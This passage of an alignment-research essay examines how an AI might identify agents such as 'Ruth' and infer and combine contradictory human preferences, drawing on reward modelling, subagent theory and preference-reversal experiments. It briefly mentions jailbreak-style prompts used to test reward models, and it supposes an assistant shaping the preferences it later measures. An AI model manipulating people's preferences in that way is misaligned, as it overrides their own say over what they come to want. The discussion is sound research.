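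Their work also shows how closely beliefs and goals are connected. Suppose a system tries something that succeeds nine times in ten. After a success it is in room X, where action A would succeed again. After a failure it is in room Y, where only action B would succeed. It cannot tell the rooms apart. If it wants at least one success, it should do B, because if it is in room X it has already succeeded. An observer who sees it do B could equally well conclude that it believes it is in room Y, or that it thinks room X is nine times as likely but doesn't care what happens there. So the observer can't work out what the system believes first and then use that to infer its goals.

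Related work examines a system's internal states. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) treats these states as possible beliefs and defines mathematically when an interpretation stays consistent as the states change. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds a goal, and counts a system as a rational agent if its physical dynamics fit both the beliefs and the best actions for that goal. This condition is hard for any one interpretation to meet, but there may be many interpretations to try. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) is even more permissive and accepts any goal for any agent.

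Critch defines boundaries using Markov blankets, without referring to goals. But Markov blankets also fit things that nobody would call agents. One example is a cube of sea water in which, at each time step, heat and motion pass only from one thin layer to the next. We can treat the cube's outermost layer as its passive boundary, the layer beneath that as its active boundary, and the rest as its viscera. The sea then affects the viscera only through the passive boundary, and the viscera affect the sea only through the active one. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore both zero, so by Critch's measure this arbitrary piece of the sea has a better boundary than any human being.

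Some researchers accept the consequence. As McGregor and colleagues point out, proponents of the free energy principle, a theory mainly applied in neuroscience, have attributed mental states to non-living systems since their earliest papers. Anyone who wants to exclude the sea water has to add a condition. They might require the system to maintain its boundary, but then they need to distinguish maintaining a boundary from merely having one. The natural way is to say that the system would act to repair its boundary, which is Kenton's test with survival as the goal.

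One simple way to find people without mentioning goals is to look for human bodies. A program could recognise Ruth by her tissues or her DNA, and that may be enough for a rule against cutting people open. But it would also recognise her corpse, and it would not distinguish her decision to go north from a sneeze. To help her, an AI has to know which of the things her body does are choices.

### Where Ruth ends

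Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already drawn the system's boundary, so their method can only assess a boundary it is given. Their formula can still show how much the result depends on that boundary. Suppose Ruth always goes to the better market over twenty days, and selling bread is the only goal on the list.

First, we draw the box around Ruth in the mornings, when her only input is one of two words. She reads each word on ten mornings and obeys it every time. For an observer with no prior idea how often she obeys a given word, the probability of ten out of ten is 1/11. The device description uses a separate rate for each word, so it gives her behaviour a probability of 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. The agent description uses one error rate for all twenty mornings, so it gives the same behaviour a probability of 1/21. The odds that she is an agent are therefore 121/21, or about 6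 to 1.

If the box is enlarged to include the notebook and start from the evening phone call, the input is one of twenty different messages, each of which Ruth hears only once. A device needs a separate response to every message, so its probability is 1/2²⁰, while the agent's is still 1/21. For the same twenty journeys, the odds rise to about 50,000 to 1 in the agent's favour. They rise because Ruth works out the best market inside the larger box but before the smaller one begins.

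Kenton's procedure starts from a list of variables and groups decisions that serve the same utility. Ruth's notebook entries and her journeys both serve her takings, so they belong to one agent. But if the model leaves out her act of writing, the procedure labels the entry itself a decision, so the notebook seems to be making the choice.

| Box | Odds of agent against device, from the formula of Orseau and colleagues | Result of the procedure of Kenton and colleagues |
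|---|---|---|
| Ruth in the mornings | About 6 to 1 | An agent, if she learns that the customers have moved |
| Ruth with her notebook | About 50,000 to 1 | One agent with two decisions |
| Ruth and Owen | About 50 billion to 1 | One agent if they share a goal, otherwise two |
| The firm | Depends on how it sets prices | An agent if it would change its prices when its customers changed |

The figure for the couple assumes that Owen never goes to the wrong market either. It shows that the couple is better described as an agent than as a device, but we also want to know whether they are one agent or two. The same formula favours one agent by 21 to 1, simply because that description needs one error rate instead of two. If Owen goes to the wrong market on four mornings, the formula favours two agents by about 4 to 1. An AI that has to decide whose wishes to respect should not count the couple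 as one agent or two according to how well Owen follows directions.

The other method merges the couple for a different reason. Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to a human and a robot with the same utility and find that it wrongly identifies them as a single agent. The grouping rule also merges Ruth and Owen even if they share only one concern, such as the takings, and she also cares about her choir and he about fishing. If the model records her half of the takings separately from his, and each cares only about their own half, they count as two agents again. Kenton and colleagues hope to separate such cases in future by considering what each agent knows.

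Kenton and colleagues use a firm that sets its price to maximise profit as an example of an agent. Such a firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. If Ruth's firm always charges its costs plus 30 per cent, its price won't respond to such a change, and the rule is short enough that "device" describes the firm well. Ruth and Owen would presumably abandon the rule if the customers left, so the firm passes the test when its owners are included, as the thermostat does when its designers are.

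Whether to describe the firm as one agent or several also depends on the level of detail. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another predicts how good they will be. A detailed model contains two agents with different goals and a coarser one contains a single agent, and they consider both accurate. When an AI has to help somebody, the choice between descriptions can cause harm. If it serves the couple as one agent, it may be unable to account for Ruth's wish to leave Owen. If it serves the firm, it may treat the employees as mere parts. If it doesn't count the notebook as part of the agent, it may throw away what is in effect her memory.

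### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making some choices that the system does not settle. They start from four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. They argue that each condition requires a choice:

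- For the boundary, they use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on the activity.
- Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes are in the model. Kenton and colleagues say the same about their own method.
- Some goal fits any behaviour, even that of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, so an observer has to choose which goals count as meaningful.
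- A fixed rule that links inputs to actions is adaptive if any change of action counts, but it isn't if only a change of rule does.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal proof for later. They anticipate an obvious objection to their argument about the first condition, that Ruth and Ruth with her notebook are different systems, so it is no surprise that they have different properties. They answer that the other three conditions depend on a frame anyway.

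The boundary can nevertheless affect the other conditions, even when nothing about the agent changes. Suppose Ruth decides by tossing a coin. If the boundary includes the coin, her behaviour is random, and by the theorem of McGregor and colleagues no goal makes it the only best behaviour. If the boundary excludes the coin, she responds to it in a perfectly regular way, and some goal does make her behaviour the only best one.

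Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which is the weak point in their argument. An answer can depend on a choice without every choice being equally good. They accept this when they suggest looking for principles to select frames, perhaps by how well each frame predicts or explains. Judging frames by prediction would rule out one that treats a stone as an agent trying to convince everyone it is a stone. It might not settle whether an AI should treat a married couple as one agent or two, because both descriptions may predict well. The designers then need a different kind of reason, such as that Ruth and Owen can each be hurt separately. That reason is a normative assumption, and the designers have to make it before they infer any preferences.

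### Whether agency is a natural kind

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is, regardless of anyone's interests. Some AI safety writers deny that agency is one. They see a person as a mesh of impulses, emotions and habits, and "agent" as a convenient summary of how that mesh makes decisions. They compare this view with Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, on which questions about whether someone is still the same person are really questions about other facts. The summary works well for humans but may mislead us about other systems. They mainly worry that people who treat agency as a natural kind come to see utility maximisers as real agents and everyone else as poor imitations. This is a fair complaint against solution.py and Kosoy's measure g, which both treat whatever doesn't fit a utility function as error.

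Some reply that the critics set too strict a standard for natural kinds. On a view that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, a kind is natural if it is useful in our best scientific theories, and agency meets that standard as well as many concepts in biology do. A stricter standard might also rule out species. Others reply that the complaint concerns utility maximisation, which many accounts of agency leave out. Still others argue that because evolution has repeatedly produced animals that sense, move and pursue things, the concept of agency picks out something widespread and real. The critics accept much of this, but add that evolution often produces traits that are only good enough.

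Kosoy gives a more practical answer to such doubts. People who work on AI safety start out interested in goal-directed systems, because they want AIs to achieve goals and fear AIs with bad ones. That justifies using the concept for AIs, but it doesn't show that the concept fits Ruth, who has to be identified whether or not she is much of a maximiser.

For finding people, the dispute matters mainly in unfamiliar cases. A search needs a criterion that gives acceptable answers, and several would pick out Ruth as she is today. If agency is a loose summary of many facts, those criteria may give different answers when the facts no longer occur together. Suppose an AI assistant replaces the notebook and starts choosing the market, while Ruth carries the bread wherever it tells her. The pair still goes to the right place every morning, so its odds of being an agent are as high as ever. But if someone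 moved the customers and told only Ruth, the pair might not adapt, and the decision would no longer seem to be hers.

### A test for agents and a theory of what they want

Every definition that separates Ruth from a cube of sea water refers to goals at some point, except the one that searches for human bodies. People who want to identify agents directly therefore cannot claim to do without goals. But the goal used to recognise an agent can be much cruder than a goal that someone could act on. A naturalist can see that a fox is hunting before she knows whether it is after a mouse or a vole. She has attributed a goal to the fox without listing its preferences or combining them.

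The same is true of the formal tests. Kenton's procedure can show that Ruth's choices are about her takings without showing how much she would give up for them, and MacDermott's score can be high for a goal that is only a step towards something else. An AI could use such a goal to identify Ruth as an agent and then discard the goal. This is useful to those who want to protect or empower people, because they can recognise an agent without fitting a complete utility function. It also partly supports the modest claim behind solution.py, that a search needs no separate stage for defining preferences.

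It gives less support to the idea that the same search will produce a utility function good enough to act on. Ruth's journeys show that she cares about her takings, or at least that they guide her choice of market, but not whether she would rather run a smaller bakery and have her evenings free. An AI choosing between higher takings and free evenings on her behalf would need to know which she prefers, and she may want both.

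## Do contradictory preferences have to be combined explicitly?

An AI that acts for Ruth has to weigh her takings against her evenings. Armstrong's synthesis does this in explicit steps, while the method in the 2019 comment does it implicitly, by fitting a utility function. A small example with illustrative figures makes the two easier to compare.

### Cake on seven evenings in ten

Helen eats cake on seven evenings in ten and wishes she craved it less. Suppose a synthesis gives her craving a weight of 3 and her concern for her health a weight of 2, so that she should have the cake. Her wish to crave it less is a meta-preference. If it halves the weight of the craving to 1.5, she should skip the cake, but a cut of a quarter would leave the craving at 2.25 and she should still have it. Unless Helen also has a view about how large the cut should be, the designers have to choose its size.

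We can fit a utility function to her choices with the logistic formula common in reward models. If d is the utility of cake minus the utility of going without, then 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. An AI that maximised this function would serve cake every evening, including the three when she would have gone without.

A defender of the implicit route can object that this ignores most of the evidence, because Helen also talks. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows how to include what she says. It treats every kind of feedback, whether a demonstration, a comparison or a sentence, as a noisy choice from a set of options, so an AI can fit one reward function to all the feedback.

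Suppose Helen says n times that she would rather not have cake, and β measures how reliable a statement is compared with an evening's choice. The fit turns against cake when

n × β > 7 − 3 = 4.

So the answer depends on how often somebody asks her, how long the AI has been watching, and the designers' choice of β. After 100 evenings at the same rate, the threshold is 40, so the longer she keeps giving in, the more often she has to object.

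She says she wishes she craved cake less, which is not a choice between cake and no cake. Somebody has to write a rule that links her wish to outcomes. The wish counts against cake if it means she prefers evenings without cake, but it has no bearing on cake if it means she prefers evenings without the craving, whatever she eats.

The AI could also model her as two subsystems. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping he will take the bowl away. They model such a person as an impulsive system 1, which goes for the next crisp, and a system 2 that looks ahead. If Helen's system 1 decides on a share p of evenings and always takes cake, and her system 2 takes cake on a share q of the others, then

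0.7 = p + (1 − p)q.

Her evenings do not determine p. If p is 0.4, q is 0.5 and system 2 is indifferent. If p is 0.6, q is 0.25 and system 2 would rather go without.

| What the AI fits | Advantage of cake |
|---|---|
| Ten evenings | 0.85 |
| Ten evenings and one statement against cake (β = 1) | 0.56 |
| Ten evenings and ten statements against cake (β = 1) | −0.62 |
| System 2, if system 1 decides on 40% of evenings | 0 |
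| System 2, if system 1 decides on 60% of evenings | −1.10 |

Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the perspective that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. This seems right when someone is deciding whether to eat crisps, but if a woman is starving herself according to a careful plan, it would mean treating a plan that comes from her illness as what she actually wants.

Helen's preferences may be consistent. Suppose we count the craving as part of the outcome and assign a utility of 3 to an evening without it, 2 to an evening with the craving and cake, and 1 to an evening with the craving and no cake. This single function explains both why she eats cake when she craves it and why she wants to be rid of the craving. An AI that used it would help her lose the craving and let her eat cake in the meantime, which is a better plan than either the synthesis or the first fit produced. This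 counts in favour of the 2019 comment, because it shows that a sufficiently detailed world model can resolve some contradictions without weighing preferences against each other. It would not resolve them all, since on an evening when she craves cake, Helen may want both to eat it and to resist.

### Her say in the result, and the chance to check it

In the synthesis, Helen's wish changes how much weight her craving gets, no matter how many evenings she has given in to it. In the fit, her wish is just one more observation, and other observations can outnumber it. If the AI learns only from her behavior, she has no way to object except by acting differently.

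*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) calculates how much a user would have to turn down to steer a system toward what she wants. Someone opens a music service to hear calm music while working, and the service earns more the longer she listens. If livelier music keeps her listening twice as long, the service earns more from offering calm music only if she turns down more than half of the sessions that offer the livelier kind. Helen might similarly have to skip whole dinners to teach a dinner-planning assistant what she wants.

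A fitted score also doesn't reflect how much was at stake on each evening. Suppose that on the seven evenings when Helen is tired, cake makes her better off by 1, and on the other three, it makes her worse off by 4. On average, cake makes her worse off by 0.5, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, but the score fitted to her choices still favors cake by 0.85.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (*Distributional Preference Learning*, 2023) would call her tiredness hidden context, something that affects a choice but is missing from the data. They prove that the usual fit then ranks options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each option wins. This ranking agrees with average utility if the hidden context disturbs every option independently and in the same way. But in general, no method can reliably recover average utilities from choices alone, even with unlimited data. They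 add that people who know how the fit works have a reason to misreport their preferences. Helen, for instance, could complain about cake five times instead of once.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of utilities, and it shows that implicit methods need not be opaque. They trained it on comparisons of chatbot answers, half of which raters had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. In one version, the answers explained 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in utility when the model learned from each half separately, but only 53 per cent when it learned from both together, a drop that revealed a conflict nobody had labelled.

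Siththaranjan and colleagues then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 per cent of them. A version of their model that scored each answer by the pessimistic end of its range did so for 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2 per cent compared with the ordinary model's 68.2. But a wide range doesn't show whether the cause is two raters who disagree, two different standards or a single rater who was tired.

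The explicit route has a simpler advantage here, because Helen can see that the designers halved the weight of her craving and ask why. That advantage shrinks as the list grows, because she could approve each item without foreseeing their combined effect. The robot that sorted bleggs and rubes lost its caution because of a meta-preference that was plainly visible.

### Steiner's demand

Steiner wanted the AI to model people as they wish to be modelled. He developed the idea in a series of posts about Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a measure tends to break its connection with what people wanted it to measure. In one of his examples, dolphins got a fish from their trainers for each piece of litter they brought from the pool, and they learned to hoard litter and tear it into smaller pieces. We can tell this went wrong because "the trainers want a clean pool" explains the trainers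 far better than any other account.

Steiner, in *Reducing Goodhart*, calls a preference competent if attributing it to someone is very useful for predicting them. One possible measure is the number of bits the attribution saves in prediction minus the number needed to describe the model. Over 100 evenings, knowing that Helen takes cake 70 per cent of the time saves about 12 bits compared with treating each choice as a coin toss. Knowing that she wants to be free of the craving saves bits in predicting other things, such as what she says to friends and which way she walks home. Both preferences may be competent, but the measure doesn't show which matters more to her.

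In such cases, Steiner would have the AI learn which model of her she would choose. But her opinion about models is itself a preference, and the AI needs some model of her to infer it. We could write the condition as

M = W(M),

where W(M) is the model that Helen wants the AI to use, according to model M. More than one model may satisfy it. If M covers only what she eats, it contains no opinions about models, so the AI has no reason to change it. If M includes what she says, the AI may learn that she regards the craving as something that happens to her and switch to the model with two subsystems. That model gives her considered remarks more weight, and they continue to support it.

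In *Goodhart*, the last post of the series, Steiner accepts the circularity and also that where the AI ends up depends on where it starts. Designers have to tell it at the outset to learn from human beings and not, say, from the evolutionary process that produced them.

Steiner said he had not formalised the process, and that any formula he could write would hide the hard problems in terms such as a measure of how agent-like a model is, or a function that compares plans described in different concepts. The post lists how to turn someone's higher-order preferences into changes in the learning procedure as an unsolved problem. In Helen's case, nobody knows how to get from "I wish I craved it less" to a particular change in the model, whereas Armstrong's halving is a definite proposal, though an arbitrary one.

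Steiner says more about how an AI should combine models that disagree. Suppose it has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine give a strange meal 2 out of 10 and one gives it 1,000. The average is 101.8, so an AI that averaged the scores would serve the strange meal over any good dinner. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic models, much as the cautious reward model did with harmful answers. He thinks most people would want this, since they would rather not live in a world where reasonable models of them no longer agree. People can therefore have a say in how the models are combined, even if no one writes down a list of weighted preferences.

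### When no single utility function fits

All these methods end by ranking cake against no cake. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a sensible system may have no such ranking. He imagines an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and a pizza with both to a pizza with one. If it has only one of the toppings, it won't swap it for the other. Its preferences are incomplete, like those of someone torn between music and medicine.

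A committee of two behaves the same way if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other only about mushrooms, and each can veto any change. Its preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can charge it for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. Wentworth argues that for any such preferences over finitely many options, some committee of utility maximisers with vetoes would make the same choices.

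A logistic fit gives a misleading result here. Suppose the agent starts with pepperoni seven times and mushroom three times, and refuses every swap. The fit gives pepperoni an advantage of 0.85, the same as for Helen's cake, but this reflects only what the agent started with. Helen's evenings could likewise reflect only what she was served, if someone else puts cake on the table seven times and fruit three times and she eats what is there.

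Preferences can also depend on the past. One of Wentworth's travellers prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he says he ran into the same problem when he looked for the utility function of a financial market. Nobody can extract free money from an ideal market, yet it need not behave like an expected utility maximiser. Its behaviour depends on how wealth has come to be distributed among its traders, who will never vote to redistribute it.

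Wentworth suspected that people are similar. If an AI could scan all the connections in a human brain, he would bet that it would find several optimisers negotiating with one another, not just one. That would be a problem for the 2019 comment, because a program like solution.py might return Helen's parts, each with its own utility function, without combining them.

Her behaviour wouldn't show what the parts are, either. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* pointed out that many different committees can produce the same preferences. For example, adding a second pepperoni lover to the pizza committee changes no decisions, because he vetoes only what the first already vetoes. But an AI that gave each member one vote would then favour pepperoni by two to one.

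### Whether the parts would agree to become one

Wentworth later withdrew part of his argument. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) describes two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. Swapping mushroom for anchovy is worth −1 to John and +2 to David, so John vetoes it. Swapping anchovy for pepperoni is worth +2 to John and −1 to David, so David vetoes it. If they agree in advance to allow both swaps, and each happens equally often, they go from mushroom to pepperoni and both gain 1. If one swap comes up more often, they can allow it only some of the time. With the vetoes gone, the pair has a complete ranking and acts like a single utility maximiser.

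This gives subagents a reason to merge, but the post lists several conditions. Both sides must expect the same offers, or they may not find terms that suit them both. They must look ahead when they make the deal, and the bargaining must not break down. Helen's craving meets none of these conditions if it only responds to the cake in front of it. Her system 2 can stop buying cake, but that is not a bargain that benefits both parts. And if her parts did strike a deal, the terms would depend on each part's bargaining power, and she might not endorse them.

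One reader questioned whether people would want to complete their preferences. A man who is going to have children may now regard different possible children as equally good. Once he has children, he will refuse to exchange them for others, whatever the reward. By the logic of the contract, he should arrange now to accept the reward later, but few parents would see that as an improvement. Another contributor described a rule for choosing that lets an agent keep gaps in its preferences and still never do worse than it could have done, given its knowledge and values.

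*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) asks when every part gains from joining a whole. It combines the parts by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. Suppose that one part of Helen would choose cake 98 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, with equal weights. The odds of cake are then

√(49 × 1/9) = 7/3,

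or seven evenings in ten. The part that wants cake gets it less often than it would alone, and the part that wants to go without gets its way on 30 per cent of evenings instead of 90. Both lose. With only two outcomes, the combined probability always lies between those of the parts, so two parts that disagree can never both gain. The paper proves that groups in which every part gains do exist, but Helen would need a third possibility, such as cake only at weekends.

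### Preferences that nobody has settled yet

Armstrong argued in *Humans are not agents* that people do not behave like idealised agents over long periods. He imagines someone who does not want to live beyond a hundred but who, every year, wants to live to the next. If every yearly wish were met, she would live forever. A model fitted to her choices would favour the yearly wishes simply because there are so many of them, while a synthesis would look for a meta-preference to decide between those wishes and her wish not to live past a hundred.

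A person with contradictory preferences may not have a settled way to resolve them. In Armstrong's example, someone is about to meet one of two philosophers. One would persuade her to follow her long-term preferences and the other her short-term ones, and she will never change her mind after the first meeting. She has to meet one of them, so whoever arranges her schedule cannot avoid deciding which preferences she ends up following. Armstrong expects that an AI that helps people while learning what they want will have many opportunities to influence their preferences in this way.

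Helen's assistant could suggest supper with a friend who has given up sugar or with one who bakes, and its choice may affect what she comes to prefer. If the assistant estimates her utility function a month later, it may find a settled preference with no sign of how she came by it. If the designers had used an explicit synthesis of her preferences, they would at least have had to write down what to do when the meta-preference was missing.

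## Are preferences real features of people?

Helen's assistant could create the preference it later measures, so it is unclear what the measurement was supposed to find in her. niplav (2023), a blogger who sees several problems with preference utilitarianism, separates two questions. The first is which physical systems have preferences, which was the question in the case of Ruth and her notebook. The second is where in such a system the preferences are. A program could easily find Helen and still find nothing inside her that corresponds to "prefers cake to fruit".

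### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Two reasonable ways of asking people what they prefer can produce opposite answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

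In one pair, the safe bet is worth $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. Students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but when students had chosen the safe bet, they asked more for the long shot 83 per cent of the time.

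Indifference between the bets doesn't explain the participants' reversals. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the strength of their choices at 3.10 when they chose the safe bet and then reversed, and at 3.06 when they chose it and stayed consistent. The effect also persisted with real money, in a later experiment where fourteen students made each choice three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel.

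Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 volunteers gambled with chips they had bought. After a player named a price for a bet, the wheel set the dealer's offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the player played the bet. Under this rule, players do best by naming the price the bet is worth to them. If a bet is worth 4 chips to a player who asks for 6, and the dealer offers 5, the player keeps the bet and misses the chance to sell it for more than it is worth to them.

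| Participants | Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary money | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary money | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, selling prices, real money | 81% | 10% |

Each percentage is a share of the occasions on which people had chosen the bet named first.

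Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by the way people set prices. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. If someone makes only 80 per cent of the adjustment needed to reach the average value, the price of the safe bet falls from $4 to $3.96, but the price of the long shot falls only from $16 to about $6.35. In the first experiment, students priced the safe bets 7 cents below their average value and the long shots $3.56 above it.

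Choosing has no such starting point, and the second experiment suggests that it works differently. Students chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34 per cent of the time when the safe bet did. The size of the loss made no such difference to their prices, which rose with the size of the prize. The prize had almost no effect on their choices.

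The casino game also tested another explanation, that players enjoy gambling and ask high prices so that they can keep their bets. It included unfavourable bets, made by swapping the wins and losses. Players who enjoyed gambling should have been reluctant to pay to avoid these bets. Yet in 76 per cent of the cases where players chose the long shot from an unfavourable pair, they would also have paid more to avoid it than to avoid the safe bet.

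No utility function over these bets fits both the choices and the prices. A program that learned from the choices would often rank two bets in the opposite order from one that learned from the prices. For the favourable bets in the casino, choices and prices gave the same order for only 274 of 484 pairs, or 57 per cent.

David Grether and Charles Plott brought the effect to other economists' attention in 1979, and it has been reproduced many times since. Slovic later reported that most people who saw that their answers were inconsistent, and had the chance to change one, kept both. Some economists attribute the reversals to random variation in people's answers, which each procedure pushes in a different direction. In one experiment, people's apparent attitude to risk under one procedure did not predict their attitude under another, but how erratically they answered under one did predict how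 erratically they answered under the other. If that result holds generally, how erratically people answer is a more stable feature of them than their attitude to risk.

This evidence is limited because Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the bets so that neither was clearly better. Nobody has shown that people would reverse as readily between winning $4 and losing $4. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews related research in which people come to value an option more because they chose it, most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. People therefore seem to construct preferences mainly where they had no firm view. Lichtenstein and Slovic also wrote that crude strategies of judgement can "do an injustice" to a person's "underlying system of values", which assumes that the person has one.

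Armstrong already describes the completed utility function as constructed, so for him the difficulty arises earlier, in the short questions he would use to fill gaps. "Which would you rather play?" and "What would you sell this for?" are both short, and neither is obviously leading. His synthesis would need a rule for deciding how much each answer counts.

### The search for value in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for preferences more directly. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported on monkeys that chose between different amounts of two drinks while electrodes recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. If a monkey's choices showed that it valued one drop of grape juice as much as three drops of apple juice, some neurons would respond about equally when it chose either amount, and more strongly when it chose twice as much. Such a neuron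 seems to put both drinks on one scale, much as a utility function does. Brain imaging has found related signals in people, and Kanwal and Tran cite studies in which a difficult choice left lasting changes in these signals.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not store or calculate value at all. Trial and error can train a tendency to act without recording what the action is worth. A rat that finds food after pressing the left lever may simply become more likely to press it again. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites them for the possibility that habits guide people without any explicit representation of values. The recordings do not rule this out, because a neuron that fires more for a better drink could be tracking something that usually accompanies value, such as how much attention the drink attracts.

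Someone who stores a value for each of twenty foods needs only twenty numbers to choose between any two of them, whereas storing a separate tendency for each pair would take 190. The brain therefore probably uses stored values for at least some of the things it often compares. But a single stored number for each bet can't easily explain preference reversals, because someone who used the same numbers to choose between two bets and to price them would not reverse. People may have stored values for familiar drinks but not for unfamiliar gambles.

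People could still have preferences even if Hayden and Niv are right. A glass can be fragile without containing a part that stores its fragility, because "fragile" describes what the glass would do if someone dropped it. Similarly, "Helen prefers tea to coffee" may describe what she would do across many situations. That is enough for a method that works from her policy. It is less useful to Armstrong, because Helen may choose tea out of habit, without making a mental comparison that he could find.

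### Something more basic than preference

In the 2019 thread, Gordon Worley went further than the comment about solution.py. He suggested that preferences, as researchers usually model them, are an illusion produced by some simpler operation, rather than a natural category. He thought this operation might be something like error minimisation and homeostasis, the process that keeps a quantity such as body temperature near a fixed level. He called this only a working guess and still considered Armstrong's more detailed model a useful starting point.

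One fixed level can explain many preferences. A man who wants a coat in January and a cold drink in July seems to want opposite things, but in both cases he is keeping his temperature x close to the same level x*. He acts to reduce

(x − x*)².

Negating this expression gives a utility function that ranks temperatures by how close they are to x*. So homeostasis may explain where the man's preferences come from, but the explanation still includes a ranking of outcomes. It also has to account for the mountaineer who puts up with cold and hunger to reach a summit. The mountaineer can't reduce every error at once, so a theory needs a weight for each one, which is Armstrong's problem of weights again.

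An AI guided by error minimisation would face another problem. If error is the gap between what a person expects and what they get, the AI can close it by changing either one. It could feed a hungry man or get him used to hunger. To rule out the second option, the designers would have to say which expectations the AI must not change, and it is hard to see how they could do this without asking what the man wants.

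In a 2020 essay on what he called the pointers problem, John Wentworth argued that human values depend on variables in people's own models of the world, including variables they never observe directly. Suppose Nora wants the woods behind her house to be healthy. She can't observe their health directly, so she judges it by the green leaves and the birdsong, but she would not be satisfied with painted leaves and loudspeakers.

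An AI might model the same wood as billions of cells, none of them labelled "healthy". To serve Nora, it needs a function that maps its description of the wood to her concept of a healthy one. Several functions may fit, and they may differ on, for example, whether losing old trees in a storm is damage or renewal. If Nora also believes that a spirit lives in the oldest oak, and she wants that spirit to be content, the AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to the spirit.

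For solution.py, this means that a utility function over the pieces of its physical model is not yet a function over the things Nora cares about. The program would also have to recover her concepts, which is close to what Armstrong calls symbol grounding. Preferences can therefore still be real despite the pointers problem, but they depend on the person's world model, which is also where Armstrong looks for them.

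In later work with David Lorell, Wentworth treats reward signals, such as the pleasure of a good meal, as evidence about a person's values. Suppose a man is unsure whether he values painting, and thinks the chance is 50 per cent. He expects to feel satisfied after an afternoon's painting with probability 0.9 if he values it and 0.2 if he doesn't. If he does feel satisfied, the probability that he values painting rises to

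0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82.

But if he knows that he has taken a drug that would give him a 90 per cent chance of feeling this way in either case, the feeling is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. This explains how someone can enjoy a drug intensely without concluding that it is what they care about. It also allows people to be wrong about their own values and to learn more about them.

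The account has to say what the evidence is evidence of, so it too places preferences somewhere else. Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a fictional character, about whom some statements are right and others wrong even though he does not exist. A reader can be wrong about the colour of Harry Potter's eyes, but there is no right answer about what he ate on a day the books skip. The experiments leave us with similar cases. "Would you rather win $4 or lose $4?" has a right answer, but a choice between two carefully matched bets may not.

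### The case against preferentism

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, accepts that people have preferences but argues that these are not basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. The paper divides the preferentist approach into four theses, which researchers often accept together.

| Thesis | Main objection | Proposed alternative |
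|---|---|---|
| People act roughly as if they maximised a utility function | People make systematic errors, and a bare ranking omits their reasons | Model how people with limited time and attention turn values into choices |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too | An agent with gaps in its preferences can still avoid exploitation | Build tools that rank outcomes only within a task |
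| An AI aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences | Preferences change, and they depend on context and on other people | Hold the AI to the standard of a good assistant |
| An AI aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences | Comparing one person's gains with another's needs a further ethical argument | Hold each AI to standards that the people it affects could agree on |

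The objection to the first thesis is that a preference only ranks one thing above another. To extend someone's preferences to new cases in a way they would endorse, an AI has to know why they hold them. The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty or health, then weighs the results against one another as far as they can, and finally decides.

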